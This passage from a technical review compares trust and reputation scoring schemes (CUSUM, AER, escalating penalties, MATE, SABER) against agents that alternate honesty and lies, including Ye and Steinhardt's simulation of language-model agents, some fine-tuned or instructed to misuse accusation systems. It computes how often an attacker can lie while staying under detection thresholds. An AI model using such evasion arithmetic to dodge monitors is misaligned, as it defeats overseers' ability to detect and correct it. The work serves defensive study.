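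The result for hidden Markov models contradicts the earlier studies. Parhizkar and colleagues explain that Moe's simulations had only one agent to assess. With ten agents, the system gets few reports about those it doesn't choose, so it has little data to learn their states from. This fits ElSalamouny's finding that learned models do badly on short records.

The trial is weaker evidence about forgetting, because the researchers report only one forgetting factor, 0.8, which gives all past reports together the weight of about five. They tuned the limit of 12 on the first kind of behaviour and kept it for the rest, but a milder forgetting factor might have done better when agents alternated or varied at random. Even so, the full count did well with random behaviour, which agrees with the error analysis of forgetting, and the change test kept that advantage because it rarely detected a change.

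The benefit of dropping an agent also depends on having a better one to turn to. Parhizkar and colleagues warn that their method would do badly if an agent got worse but was still the best available. They suggest keeping such an agent until another comes close to its score, though they haven't tested this.

### When the attacker chooses the moment

The main objection to all these models is that an attacker can choose when to switch, for example by waiting for a valuable transaction or for a moment when the system's estimated probability of compromise is lowest. The two-state filter assumes a sensor has the same 1% chance of being compromised before every report, and the run-length method with a constant hazard rate likewise assumes a change is equally likely at every step. If the attacker times the switch, the filter's 0.17 or 0.98 is no longer a correct probability, although it may still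 be a useful warning.

Liu and Datta (2012), in *Modeling Context Aware Dynamic Trust Using Hidden Markov Model*, accept that agents may change strategically to increase their profits. They criticize most hidden Markov trust models for using only the outcomes of past interactions. Their model also uses the context of each interaction. For instance, if a seller has so far been honest only on small sales, its good record is weak evidence that it will be honest on a large sale. This helps when the system can observe what makes a particular moment attractive for cheating.

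CUSUM has a more general answer, based on a criterion Gary Lorden proposed in 1971. It judges a test by its average delay in the worst case, over all possible times of change and all possible records before the change. *Sequential change detection revisited* (Moustakides, 2008) shows that Lorden's criterion lets the chance of a change at any time depend in any way on what the observer has seen, whereas two other standard criteria, by Albert Shiryaev and Moshe Pollak, allow no such dependence. Lorden's criterion therefore covers an attacker who reads every report the system receives and picks the worst moment to begin.

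CUSUM's average delay is longest when the change starts with S at zero. The 4.4 reports in the comparison above is the average delay from that point, so an attacker who knows S can't lengthen it by choosing when to start. Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other test with at least as long an average time before a false alarm has a shorter worst-case delay. The full count has no comparable limit, since its delay grows with the record.

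Moustakides also warns that when researchers simulate changes at times chosen independently of the observations, they favour tests that assume such changes. The 2022 trial drew its times of change at random, so we can learn little from its results about an attacker who watches its own score.

Lorden's guarantee holds no matter when the attacker switches, but it requires the attacker to behave in a known way afterwards. If the attacker instead repeats one bad report and two good ones, the steps above take S to 2.77, then 1.21, then 0, and it never comes near 8. The attacker can therefore falsify a third of its reports indefinitely without an alarm, while a full count with a cut-off of 0.8 would limit it to a fifth. The two-state filter has the same weakness, since a con-man who waits for its score to return to 0.8 before each defection needs at most two good reports in between. Both methods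 compare an accuracy of 95% with one of 20%, and an agent that is right two thirds of the time fits 95% better.

The operator can reduce this weakness by assuming that a compromised agent behaves less badly. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) covers cases where the observer knows only a range of possible behaviours before and after the change. Under suitable conditions, the best worst-case test is a CUSUM built for the pair of behaviours that is hardest to tell apart. If honest sensors are at least 95% reliable and the operator wants to catch any that fall to 70% or less, that pair is 95% and 70%. A bad report then adds 1.79 to the score and a good one subtracts 0.31, so a con-man needs about six good reports to offset each defection. With the limit set for a similar rate of false alarms, detecting a takeover that lowers reliability to 20% takes about five reports instead of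 4.4.

This yields a limit on harm that doesn't depend on probabilities at all. As long as there is no alarm, S is at most h, so in any stretch of n reports the number of bad ones is at most

(h + 0.31·n) / 2.10

In the long run, this is about 15% of the reports, whatever pattern the attacker chooses. With the original steps, the same argument gives 36%. An operator should therefore build the test around the smallest decline that would do serious harm, even if most real attacks are more blatant.

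However, the limit is on the number of reports, and some reports may matter more than others. *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016) notes that CUSUM's optimality depends on a penalty that grows in proportion to the delay. If the penalty grows too quickly, CUSUM can be arbitrarily worse than the best test. The first false report may also do all the damage, and the attacker can keep S low by reporting everything else correctly. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) identifies this problem in scores that pool reports about different objects.

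CUSUM also doesn't specify what to do with an agent after an alarm. Dropping it for good, as in the 2022 trial, would eventually remove every honest sensor at the intersection, because false alarms occur at a rate of one per sensor every 11 hours. But if the operator resets S to zero and readmits the agent, an attacker can send three more false reports after each readmission before the next alarm.

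## The case for penalties that grow with bad behaviour

The methods so far estimate an agent's behaviour. But a strategic agent considers the scoring rule when deciding how to behave, so an operator can also use the rule to influence that decision. On this view, a loss of trust is a penalty, and it should be large enough that the agent loses more from betrayal than it gains, even if the score is then no longer the probability that the next report is consistent.

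Suppose an agent gains G from a betrayal and then needs g good reports to repair its score, each of which costs it c. Betrayal is profitable when G is greater than g·c. Under a full count with a cut-off of 0.8, g is always 4, however often the agent has betrayed before. If a false report is worth 100c to an attacker, it can keep betraying at a profit indefinitely, because each repair costs it only 4c. The operator can respond by raising g, or by making g rise with every betrayal.

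In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) sets a general requirement that reputation be harder and slower to earn than to lose. Prost cites findings from social psychology that people's trust is also much easier to destroy than to create, though not under all conditions.

### Counting a bad report several times

The simplest change to the Beta method is to count each inconsistent report k times. With the flat prior, the score becomes

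score = (1+s) / (2+s+k·f)

and an agent passes a cut-off of 0.8 if s ≥ 3 + 4k·f. With k = 3, each bad report costs 12 good ones instead of 4. An agent with 98 good reports on record falls below the cut-off at its 8th bad report instead of its 24th.

The score no longer estimates a probability. If a share p of an agent's reports is inconsistent, its score approaches (1−p)/(1+(k−1)p), which for k = 3 and p = 0.1 is 0.75 rather than 0.9. An operator could get almost the same effect by keeping the full count and raising the cut-off to 12/13, or about 0.92. An agent would then pass if s ≥ 11 + 12f, so the only difference is that a newcomer would need 11 good reports instead of 3. Like a high cut-off, a fixed factor therefore shuts out an honest sensor that is right 90% of the time, and still lets a con-man defect once in every 13 reports indefinitely.

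### How a strategic seller plans

A fixed factor is easier to defend when some bad behaviour never comes to light. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) models a seller of refurbished phones who knows which ones are bad and can describe them honestly or pass them off as good. Each buyer comes only once and sees the seller's claim and a public score. The score moves a small fraction of the way towards 1 when the seller admits that a phone is bad, and towards 0 when somebody catches a lie. Otherwise it doesn't change. A score with a forgetting factor updates in the same way once the prior has faded.

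Let u be the share of bad phones that the seller lies about, and γ the chance that a lie comes to light. The score r settles where its upward and downward movements balance, so that (1−u)(1−r) = γ·u·r. Solving for r gives

r = (1−u) / (1−u+γ·u)

If only 30% of lies are discovered, a seller who lies about half of the bad phones scores 0.77, although its true honesty rate is 0.5.

In the paper's main example, 30% of phones are good and buyers take the score at face value. A seller who always tells the truth, or always lies, sells to 30% of buyers. The best plan is to hold the score near 0.77 by telling the truth when it is lower and lying when it is higher. A seller who does this sells to 42% of buyers.

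This plan has no long phases of building up trust and then exploiting it. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that if the score adjusts slowly, no plan earns more than holding the score at the best single level. A cycle of building up credibility and using it up brings the score back to where it started, and along the way the score passes through levels at which the seller earns less. Cycles did earn more in simulations with seasonal demand, by up to 5.4%, because the seller could build up credibility for the busy months. In a steady market, though, a patient liar would mix lies and truth at a constant average rate, so a test for sudden changes would detect little.

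The whole gain comes from undetected lies. If buyers know γ and correct for it, the seller can do no better than to be always honest or always dishonest. The operator could make the same correction by moving the score 1/γ times as far for each detected lie, or 3.3 times as far in the example. The formula then reduces to r = 1−u, the seller's true rate of honesty, and the model's result for perfect detection applies. The seller sells to 30% of buyers whatever it does, and honesty earns the most if buyers lose more from a bad phone than they gain from a good one.

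In this case, a factor of k makes the score a better estimate, because each recorded lie represents others that went unrecorded. But the operator has to know roughly how many lies go unrecorded. At an intersection where other observers check nearly every object, γ is close to 1 and this argument doesn't justify a large k.

### Making each betrayal cost more than the last

With *escalation*, the penalty depends on how many bad reports came before. Ye and Steinhardt let the j-th bad report count k·j times, so f bad reports add up to k·f(f+1)/2. With the flat prior and a cut-off of 0.8, an agent then passes if

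s ≥ 3 + 2k·f(f+1)

With k = 3, it takes 12j good reports to make up for the j-th betrayal. An attacker for whom a lie is worth 100 good reports gains from the first eight betrayals but loses on the ninth, which takes 108.

A sensor that reports every five seconds makes about 6.3 million reports a year. A con-man that keeps its score at 0.8 could falsify about 1.26 million of them under a full count, 485,000 if bad reports count three times, and about 1,000 under escalation.

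Escalating penalties work less well against an attacker who builds up trust first. After a perfect year, the attacker could send all 1,000 false reports in a row, which would take nearly an hour and a half. That is much shorter than the three months a full count would allow, but a forgetting factor of 0.9 would stop the attacker after two reports.

An older rule, AER, escalates in two ways. Salehi-Abari and White introduce it in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems* with a story about two bakers and a flour miller. The miller delivers good flour for ten days, waits for a baker to double her order, and then sends bad flour at the full price. One baker returns to her original order each time, and the trick keeps working on her. The other cuts her order further after each bad delivery, waits longer before raising it again, and cancels the contract after five rounds.

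AER extends a rule by Bin Yu and Munindar Singh, in which trust T runs from −1 to 1 and starts at 0. The rule has a gain rate a and a loss rate b, both between 0 and 1. (Salehi-Abari and White call them α and β, with β negative, but they have nothing to do with the Beta distribution.) When trust is positive, a good report changes it to

T ← T + a·(1−T)

and a bad report changes it to

T ← (T−b) / (1−b)

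provided that T is at least b. Other formulas apply at lower levels of trust, but they lead to the same result.

The shortfall, 1−T, shows how the two kinds of report offset each other. A good report multiplies the shortfall by 1−a, and a bad one divides it by 1−b. To undo one bad report, an agent therefore needs g good ones, where (1−a)^g = 1−b, or

g = ln(1−b) / ln(1−a)

If a and b are constant, so is g, and a con-man can repeat the same cycle forever. Making b much larger than a doesn't prevent this. In simulations with b ten times as large as a, con-men who behaved well more than ten times between defections ended up trusted.

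AER changes both rates after every bad report:

a ← a·(1−b)

b ← b + d·(1−b)

Here d is a constant between 0 and 1. The loss rate b rises towards 1, so each bad report lowers the score more, and the gain rate a falls towards 0, so each good report raises it less. Both changes raise g. The table starts from a = 0.1, b = 0.2 and d = 0.1, which Salehi-Abari and White used in a 2010 simulation.

| Bad report | Loss rate b | Gain rate a | Good reports needed to undo it |
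|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.28 | 0.080 | 4 |
| 2nd | 0.35 | 0.058 | 8 |
| 3rd | 0.42 | 0.037 | 15 |
| 4th | 0.48 | 0.022 | 30 |
| 6th | 0.57 | 0.005 | 159 |
| 8th | 0.66 | 0.0009 | 1,214 |
| 10th | 0.72 | 0.0001 | 13,624 |

Salehi-Abari and White prove that g rises in every cycle, so a con-man who keeps to a fixed cycle length cannot exploit the rule forever. They also call AER forgiving, because a finite number of good reports always restores trust. Undoing the tenth bad report takes about 19 hours at one report every five seconds.

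### Language models that report each other

The most detailed test of escalating penalties is Ye and Steinhardt's simulation of competing AI agents, which has three settings. On a social network, the agents market products, and simulated users vote for the posts they like. In a chatbot market, two agents answer the same request and compete for users' votes. On a shared lake, the agents decide how many fish to catch, and overfishing can ruin the catch for everyone. Each setting has written rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and is simulated for 15 rounds.

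Half of the agents are bad. Some are the models fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code. Others have prompts that range from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. An agent that the platform removes after an accusation earns nothing more. Ye and Steinhardt compare five ways of handling accusations:

- **Naive:** the platform removes every agent that somebody accuses.
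- **Checked:** a small language model checks each accusation, and the platform removes the accused only if the accusation holds up.
- **Backfire:** the same, but the platform also removes the accuser if the accusation fails the check.
- **RepVote:** each accusation adds the accuser's reputation to a total for the accused. The check takes place only when the total reaches 2/3, and all the accusers then gain or lose reputation.
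- **EscRepVote:** the same, but each false accusation costs the accuser more reputation than the last.

Reputation here measures how reliable an agent's accusations are, not whether it follows the rules itself. With v valid and f false accusations and a prior of Beta(α, β), it is

ρ = (α+v) / (α+β+v+φ(f))

where φ(f) is the penalty. With the Beta(2,1) prior, a new agent's reputation of 2/3 is just enough to trigger a check alone. To stay at or above that level, it needs v ≥ (α/β)·φ(f), which gives very different limits for the three penalties:

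| Penalty | φ(f) | Valid accusations needed | Share of false accusations an agent can sustain | Most false accusations in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | f | 2f | up to β/(α+β) = 1/3 | 100 |
| Fixed asymmetry, k = 3 | 3f | 6f | up to β/(αk+β) = 1/7 | 42 |
| Escalating, k = 3 | 3f(f+1)/2 | 3f(f+1) | none | 9 |

Under escalation, the number of false accusations an agent can make without ruining its reputation grows only with the square root of the total it files, so an agent that files four times as many accusations can make about twice as many false ones. If a constant share of its accusations is false, however small, its reputation eventually approaches zero.

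To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of rule-breakers removed against the share of innocent agents removed as the rounds go by. They divide the area under this curve by the area that random removal would give, so a result of 1 is no better than chance. These are the results for the fine-tuned agents and for those with explicit instructions to misuse the system, averaged over eight runs:

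| Mechanism | Social, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Social, instructed | Chatbot, instructed | Fishing, instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 2.23 |

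Backfire does best when bad agents constantly make false accusations, because each failed accusation removes the accuser. But Backfire also removes good agents for honest mistakes, and it did worse than chance with fine-tuned chatbots. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent, so it is the safest choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of attacker to expect.

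The evidence for escalation itself is weaker. EscRepVote beat RepVote in 10 of the 12 combinations, but Ye and Steinhardt didn't run the version with a fixed k, so the simulations can't separate the effect of escalation from that of a heavier penalty. The results also vary between runs. For fine-tuned agents on the social network, EscRepVote scored 2.76 over eight runs and 3.40 over four runs with the same settings. That gap is larger than the one between EscRepVote and RepVote. Fifteen rounds are also too few for the long-run argument to matter much. In 15 accusations, the fixed penalty allows an agent two false ones and escalation allows one.

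### Honest agents that make mistakes

The problem with a rule that no steady liar can survive is that an honest agent with a steady error rate can't survive it either. The rule uses only whether reports are consistent, so it treats honest errors the same as lies.

The next table shows how soon this happens to honest sensors, assuming their errors are evenly spaced. The second column uses a fixed factor of 3. The third uses the escalating count with k = 3 and a cut-off of 0.8, and the last uses the AER settings from above.

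| Sensor's reliability | Long-run score, fixed factor | Escalating count: below the cut-off for good from | AER: an error costs more trust than the sensor regains before the next, from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.75 | 2nd error (20 reports) | 3rd error (30 reports) |
| 95% | 0.86 | 4th error (80 reports) | 4th error (80 reports) |
| 99% | 0.97 | 17th error (1,700 reports) | 6th error (600 reports) |
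| 99.9% | 0.997 | 167th error (167,000 reports) | 8th error (8,000 reports) |

At the intersection, the escalating count would permanently exclude a sensor that is right 99% of the time after about two and a half hours. To last a year, a sensor would need to be right about 99.98% of the time. Under AER, even a large improvement in reliability helps little, because the penalty for an error rises steeply.

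Salehi-Abari and White tested AER only on con-men, so their simulations couldn't show how it treats honest agents who sometimes fail. In one of their examples, they describe a seller who ships 980 good microphones and 20 faulty ones every month as abusing a good reputation. That may be true, but an honest seller could also have a 2% defect rate, and AER would punish both sellers equally.

The 2009 version of AER includes a form of forgiveness that the 2010 analysis leaves out. Each good report moves the gain rate a back towards its starting value by a fraction 1−b of the gap, which helps an agent with few errors. But nothing lowers b, so every error makes the next one more damaging and slows the recovery of a. For an honest agent, forgiveness therefore delays the same outcome but doesn't prevent it.

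Ye and Steinhardt have a better answer, at least for reporting systems. Under EscRepVote, a false accusation reduces the accuser's influence but never removes the accuser. In the social setting with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire had removed about as many rule-breakers as EscRepVote by the end, but about twice the share of innocent agents. However, EscRepVote removes bad agents more slowly in some settings, because removal has to wait until other agents accuse them.

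Losing influence still matters over a longer period. By Ye and Steinhardt's formula, an honest agent whose accusations fail the check 5% of the time drops below its starting reputation after about 107 accusations and can no longer trigger a check alone. After 1,000 accusations its reputation is 0.2, and four such agents would have to agree to get one accusation checked. The platform would then ignore its most experienced honest reporters unless several of them agreed. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their analysis leaves out errors by the checking model, which would make honest agents lose influence sooner.

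### Penalties that depend on the event

A system can also avoid excluding honest agents by keeping the asymmetry fixed and making it large only where a lie would be dangerous. *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026) does this for vehicles that warn each other about potholes, accidents and closed roads. The attacker reports potholes correctly to build trust and then hides an accident near a school.

Each vehicle keeps a trust value T between 0 and 1 for every other vehicle whose reports it can check, starting at 0.5. The severity of the event and the importance of its location are both numbers from 0 to 1. Their weighted average is E = 0.6·severity + 0.4·location, and C = severity + location − severity·location is high if either of them is high. A correct report and a false one change trust as follows:

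T ← T + 0.15·E·(1−T)

T ← T·(1 − 0.75·E·C·κ)

The factor κ is 1 if both vehicles saw the event from close up, and smaller if either was far away and could have been mistaken. With κ = 1, the rule gives these counts:

| Event | False reports that take trust from 0.5 to below 0.1 | Correct reports that take it from 0.1 back to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (severity and location 0.9) | 2 | 5 |
| Trivial (severity and location 0.2) | 29 | 20 |

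A vehicle with a trust value of 0.8 that lies once about a critical event drops to 0.27. It then needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to recover, or 9 about critical ones. The penalty doesn't grow with repeated lies, so a patient attacker could keep lying about a critical event after every 43 correct reports about trivial ones.

In return, an honest vehicle that sometimes errs keeps a stable level of trust. If 5% of its reports disagree with what the other vehicle saw, its trust tends towards 0.79 on critical events and 0.91 on trivial ones. Abasıkeleş-Turgut adds further protection at the central authority, which combines the vehicles' trust values. After a round of mostly bad feedback, the authority adds a penalty to the normal update, but this penalty can cancel at most half of the remaining evidence in the vehicle's favour. It excludes a vehicle only after its combined trust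 has stayed below a threshold for three rounds in a row. Each round lasts 50 seconds, so this delays any exclusion by at least 100 seconds.

In simulations with 150 vehicles, up to 25% of them attackers, IPEK wrongly excluded between 0.9% and 15.5% of honest vehicles, depending on the attack. The Beta Reputation System with a full count excluded between 7.8% and 49.7%, although it caught attackers sooner. IPEK also weighs how credible each vehicle's feedback is and combines the feedback differently, so the asymmetric penalties may explain only part of the improvement. Even 0.9% is a lot in less than 17 minutes of simulated traffic, because the authority ignores all later feedback about an excluded vehicle and cannot readmit it.

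### Forgiveness and new identities

An operator who prefers escalation could let the escalation expire. Suppose the count of bad reports resets to zero after 100 consistent reports in a row. A sensor that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of such a run after each error, so its penalties rarely climb far. But an attacker can lie once in every 101 reports forever. Any expiry rule that protects honest agents again lets attackers lie at some steady rate, though one in 101 is much better than the one in five that a full count allows.

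Another option is to compare an agent's recent behaviour with its long-term record. *TrustGuard*, by Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu, identifies three weaknesses of decentralised reputation systems. According to Prost, these are fake transactions, dishonest feedback and *strategic oscillation*, which includes on-off attacks. Prost notes that detecting oscillation requires comparing short-term and long-term behaviour.

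A simple way to use both would be to trust an agent only while its full count and its score with a forgetting factor of 0.9 are both at least 0.8. An agent that turns bad after 98 good reports would lose trust after two bad ones. After 100 bad reports, it would need 305 good ones to regain it, the same number as with the full count alone. An honest sensor that is right 90% of the time would often lose trust for a short while, but it would not stay excluded. However, the combination would not slow the con-man any more than forgetting alone does.

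All these penalties depend on the agent having to keep its record. Prost points out that harsher losses give agents a stronger reason to abandon a damaged identity, so they work only if new identities are difficult or expensive to obtain, or start with little trust. With the flat prior, a newcomer reaches the cut-off of 0.8 after three good reports, while the escalating rule requires 12 good reports to make up for the first betrayal and 24 for the second. A seller who can open a new account would never need more than three. Ye and Steinhardt didn't test this, because no new agents could join their simulations. Roadside equipment can't change its identity as easily as a seller can, so escalation is more promising there than in an open market, provided that the equipment almost never makes mistakes.

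## The case for keeping a separate score for each object

The methods so far give each agent a single score based on all its reports. But a sensor at an intersection reports on many objects at once, and an attacker may want to deceive the system about only one of them. If the sensor describes nineteen parked cars correctly and leaves out one pedestrian, its score will mostly reflect the parked cars. The alternative is to score each agent separately on each object.

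### What one score per agent can do

MATE, which Hallyburton and Pajic tested on simulated intersections, treats trust as a hidden state that can change from one frame to the next. It keeps one Beta distribution for each agent, describing how reliable the agent's reports are, and one for each object on the merged map, describing how likely the object is to exist.

The two kinds of distribution depend on each other. A trusted agent makes the objects on its list more believable, and an agent whose list contains believable objects earns trust. MATE therefore updates them in turn, objects first and agents second. The value and confidence of each check depend on which of the two it is updating:

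| Update | Value | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 1 if the agent lists the object, 0 if it should see the object but doesn't list it | the trust score of the agent |
| Agent | the object's trust score if the agent lists it, 1 minus that score if it doesn't | higher when the object's distribution is narrower |

Suppose four observers each have a trust score of 0.8, and only one of them lists a van, although all four have a clear view of the spot. The van starts at Beta(1,1). The observer that lists it adds 0.8 to α, and the other three add 2.4 to β, so the van's trust score becomes 1.8/5.2, or 0.35. In the second step, the observer that listed the van gets a value of 0.35 and the others get 0.65. In the next frame, that observer's report counts for a little less, so the van's score falls further.

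Graded values let MATE put off deciding which observers are right. If the observers split evenly, the van's score stays near 0.5 and no observer gains or loses much trust. A yes-or-no consistency report would have to mark one side wrong.

MATE lets the distributions drift between frames, so old evidence gradually counts for less. Drift can widen an agent's distribution without changing its score, or it can pull the score back towards the prior. MATE also gives extra weight to evidence against an agent, much as the fixed penalties in the previous section do. It uses the trust scores when merging the observers' lists, so a distrusted observer has less influence on the map.

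In *Trust-Based Assured Sensor Fusion in Distributed Aerial Autonomy*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) extended the approach to simulated drones that estimate trust without a central computer. They reported that it improved surveillance and could detect malicious drones.

### How true reports hide a lie

The main objection to MATE comes from *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, which calls the problem *cross-object evidence dilution*. Suppose a compromised sensor sees ten objects in every frame. It reports nine correctly and always leaves out the tenth. With a flat prior and one full report per object, its score after n frames is

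(1 + 9n) / (2 + 10n)

A separate score for the tenth object would be 1/(2+n).

| Frames | One score for all ten objects | Separate score for the hidden object |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.892 | 0.083 |
| 100 | 0.899 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.900 | 0.001 |

The single score never falls below the cut-off of 0.8. It rises slightly as the lie continues, because the true reports accumulate nine times as fast as the false ones, so watching for longer doesn't help. The paper proves that adding more unrelated reports raises any pooled Beta score towards their own level if those reports are better than the current score.

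The arithmetic is the same as in the con-man attack, where four good reports offset one defection at a cut-off of 0.8. The con-man has to make its good reports one after another, but a sensor that sees five or more objects can make them in the same frame as the lie. It can therefore lie in every frame and never report the object it is hiding.

Forgetting doesn't solve this, since it discounts the true and false reports from a given frame equally, and the share of false ones stays at one in ten. Heavier penalties help only partly. If each bad report counts three times, the score tends to 9/12, or 0.75, and the system flags the sensor. But a sensor that sees twenty objects and reports one falsely would still score 19/22, or 0.86. An honest sensor that misses one object in ten at random would also score 0.75 and be flagged.

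That honest sensor differs from the attacker in how its errors are distributed. If it misses each object independently 10% of the time, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing a particular one in five frames running, whereas the attacker does so every time. Keeping a separate score for each object preserves this difference, which a single score would erase.

Real errors aren't independent, so the researchers measured them on OPV2V, a public set of simulated traffic scenes in which several vehicles share what they see. Most of the honest vehicles' errors were short-lived, and most of the objects they wrongly reported or missed were more than 50 metres away. An attacker has reasons to target nearby objects, which matter most for driving, and to keep lying, because a brief lie may achieve little. One tracking program that the paper cites processes 30 frames a second, and an attacker has to hide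 an established object for 60 frames in a row before the program drops it. The researchers also simulated a left turn across traffic in which the attack continuously hid an oncoming vehicle, and the turn ended in a collision.

### Scoring each agent on each object

The SABER system runs MATE unchanged and adds a second set of scores. If it kept a separate score for every combination of agent and object, each score would be based on very little evidence. An object may be in view for only a few seconds, and five vehicles watching thirty objects would need 150 distributions. SABER therefore keeps separate scores only for combinations that already look suspicious.

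SABER screens for these by running two cumulative-sum tests for each agent and each object near at least one of the vehicles. One test is for omissions and the other is for objects that no other agent reports. An omission counts only if the agent has declared that it can see the spot. The operator first measures how often such events occur in traffic without attacks, then chooses a higher rate that the test should detect. If these rates were 5% and 50%, each event would add 2.30 to the total and each frame without one would subtract 0.64. With a limit of 8, four omissions in a row or in five frames would trigger the test.

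Crossing the limit only causes SABER to examine that agent's reports about that object more closely. The operator sets the limit so that no more than a chosen share of attack-free recordings trigger an examination.

The examination needs a reference, and SABER builds it from the other agents alone. Let q be the probability that the object exists according to their reports, weighted by how far the system trusts each of them. SABER leaves the agent under examination out of these trust estimates as well, because otherwise a liar could raise its own reference by affecting how much the others count. The consistency of the agent's report is q if it lists the object and 1−q if it doesn't. The weight of that evidence is

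w = λ · |2q − 1|

where λ is a fixed multiplier of at least 1. If the other agents are evenly split, q is 0.5 and the report carries no weight. If they are nearly unanimous, it carries almost the full weight λ.

SABER then updates a Beta distribution for this pair of agent and object. The distribution starts with the agent's general MATE score as its mean, so a reliable agent begins with some trust, but it doesn't carry over the large number of reports behind that score. When the consistency v is below a set level, SABER adds w·v·ν/(ν+1) to α and w·(1−v)·ν²/(ν+1) to β, where ν is the extra weight on negative evidence.

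Take an agent with a general score of 0.9 that starts at Beta(3.6, 0.4), and let λ be 5 and ν be 3. The other agents put the probability that a pedestrian exists at 0.95, and this agent keeps leaving the pedestrian out. Each omission has a consistency of 0.05 and adds 0.17 to α and 9.62 to β:

| Omissions counted | Score for this agent and object |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.17 |
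| 3 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.099 |

These settings are only for illustration, but SABER's own cut-off in the tests was 0.1, which the fourth omission would cross. SABER also stores the contradictions found during screening, so when the fourth omission triggers the examination, the earlier three count too, with a small discount for age that the table ignores. Without this memory, the score at that moment would be 0.27 and the system would need three more frames.

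The last step caps an agent's overall score at the lowest of its separate scores. The sensor can report any number of parked cars correctly, but its overall score can't rise above its score for the hidden pedestrian. The cap disappears once the agent's reports about that object have agreed with other agents' reports for long enough.

The cap can penalize honest agents, since they too are judged by their worst object. An honest agent with 20 separate scores, each with an independent 1% chance of falling too low, would have an 18% chance of a false alarm. Screening reduces this risk by keeping most objects out of the second stage. The paper proves a limit on the extra false alarms, but the limit depends on how often honest agents make persistent errors, which has to be measured from data.

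Old evidence also fades in SABER, which limits the effect of a persistent lie. If each frame discounts past evidence by a share ρ, a lie repeated in every frame never counts for more than 1/ρ fresh reports. The operator has to choose λ large enough for that much evidence to cross the cut-off.

### Tests on shared perception

The researchers tested SABER on 688 attack cases from OPV2V, each with three to five vehicles, one of them compromised. The attacker hid real objects in 341 cases and invented objects in the other 347. Each case used a window of 30 frames, and trust scores were reset for each window. In the main test, all vehicles sent honest data for the first ten frames, and the attack ran for the next ten. The cut-off was 0.1 for SABER and 0.8 for MATE.

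In the simplest version, vehicles share finished lists of objects and the attacker edits its own list. These are the results at the end of the attack, with one object hidden or invented:

| Attack and method | Attackers caught | Honest agents flagged | Honest agents flagged before the attack | Separation (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden object, MATE | 97.22% | 14.53% | 22.81% | 0.939 |
| Hidden object, SABER | 90.29% | 3.48% | 1.52% | 0.984 |
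| Invented object, MATE | 11.36% | 10.13% | 22.25% | 0.531 |
| Invented object, SABER | 100% | 5.59% | 0.60% | 0.958 |

The last column shows how often the attacker would score lower if we drew one attacker and one honest agent at random, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It doesn't depend on the cut-off, which makes it the fairest way to compare systems with different scales.

SABER is far better against invented objects. MATE flagged attackers hardly more often than honest agents, and a separation of 0.531 means that no other cut-off would have helped much. The choice is less clear against hidden objects, where MATE caught more attackers but flagged about four times as many honest agents. An operator who can easily do without a vehicle's reports might accept that, but the false alarms would be dangerous if those reports cover blind spots that no other vehicle can see.

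The attacker told the truth about its other objects in both kinds of attack, yet MATE caught 97% of attacks that hid one object and 11% of attacks that invented one. Dilution alone can't explain that difference. The paper's second reason is that the attacker's own reports support the object it has invented.

This matters most when few vehicles are observing, and 203 of the 347 invented-object cases had only three. Suppose all three keep a trust score of 0.8 throughout and one of them invents a van. After ten frames, the van's distribution in MATE would be Beta(9,17). Its score would be 0.35, so each new lie would still count as 35% consistent. Without the liar's reports, the van would have Beta(1,17) and a score of 0.06.

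A hidden object differs from an invented one because it has a history of true reports. If all three vehicles report a real van for ten frames, the van's trust distribution reaches Beta(25,1), a score of 0.96. If one vehicle then starts omitting the van, each omission counts as only 4% consistent at first and 18% after ten more frames. The evidence against the attacker is therefore much stronger than for an invented van, even though MATE pools it with the same number of true reports.

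The researchers also tested vehicles that share *feature maps*, which are partly processed sensor data that a neural network combines and then uses to detect objects. An attacker has to alter the features to make an object disappear or appear. With one strong method of attack, SABER caught 85.92% of attackers that hid an object and flagged 1.32% of honest agents, while MATE caught 94.72% and flagged 25.95%. For invented objects, SABER caught 87.61% of attackers and flagged 1.44% of honest agents, while MATE caught 34.29% and flagged 20.70%.

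SABER caught 85.92% of attackers that used a method called SOMBRA to hide one object, but a rival system called LUCIA, which compares the feature maps directly, caught 90.91%. SOMBRA disturbs the whole map, which makes the attack easy for LUCIA to recognise. Against the other attacks, which changed only the area around the target, LUCIA did little better than chance.

### Comparing whole scenes

Another system in the test, ROBOSAC, caught fewer than 6% of attackers in the main comparison. It checks whether the objects that a group of vehicles detects together are similar enough to those the receiving vehicle detects alone. It calculates similarity by dividing the number of objects on both lists by the number on either. If the two lists would otherwise contain the same 20 objects, hiding one lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.95, still far above the minimum of 0.3 that ROBOSAC used in the test.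 A single lie therefore has little effect on the comparison within one frame, before any score accumulates.

The same problem probably affects a defence that Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose in *All Vehicles Can Lie* for cases where even the receiving vehicle's own data may be corrupt. They object that MATE needs object tracking and reasoning about what each vehicle can see. Their method instead compares the current scene with the last one it accepted. The comparison relies on consecutive frames normally being about 80% similar, whereas the similarity rarely exceeds 30% under attack.

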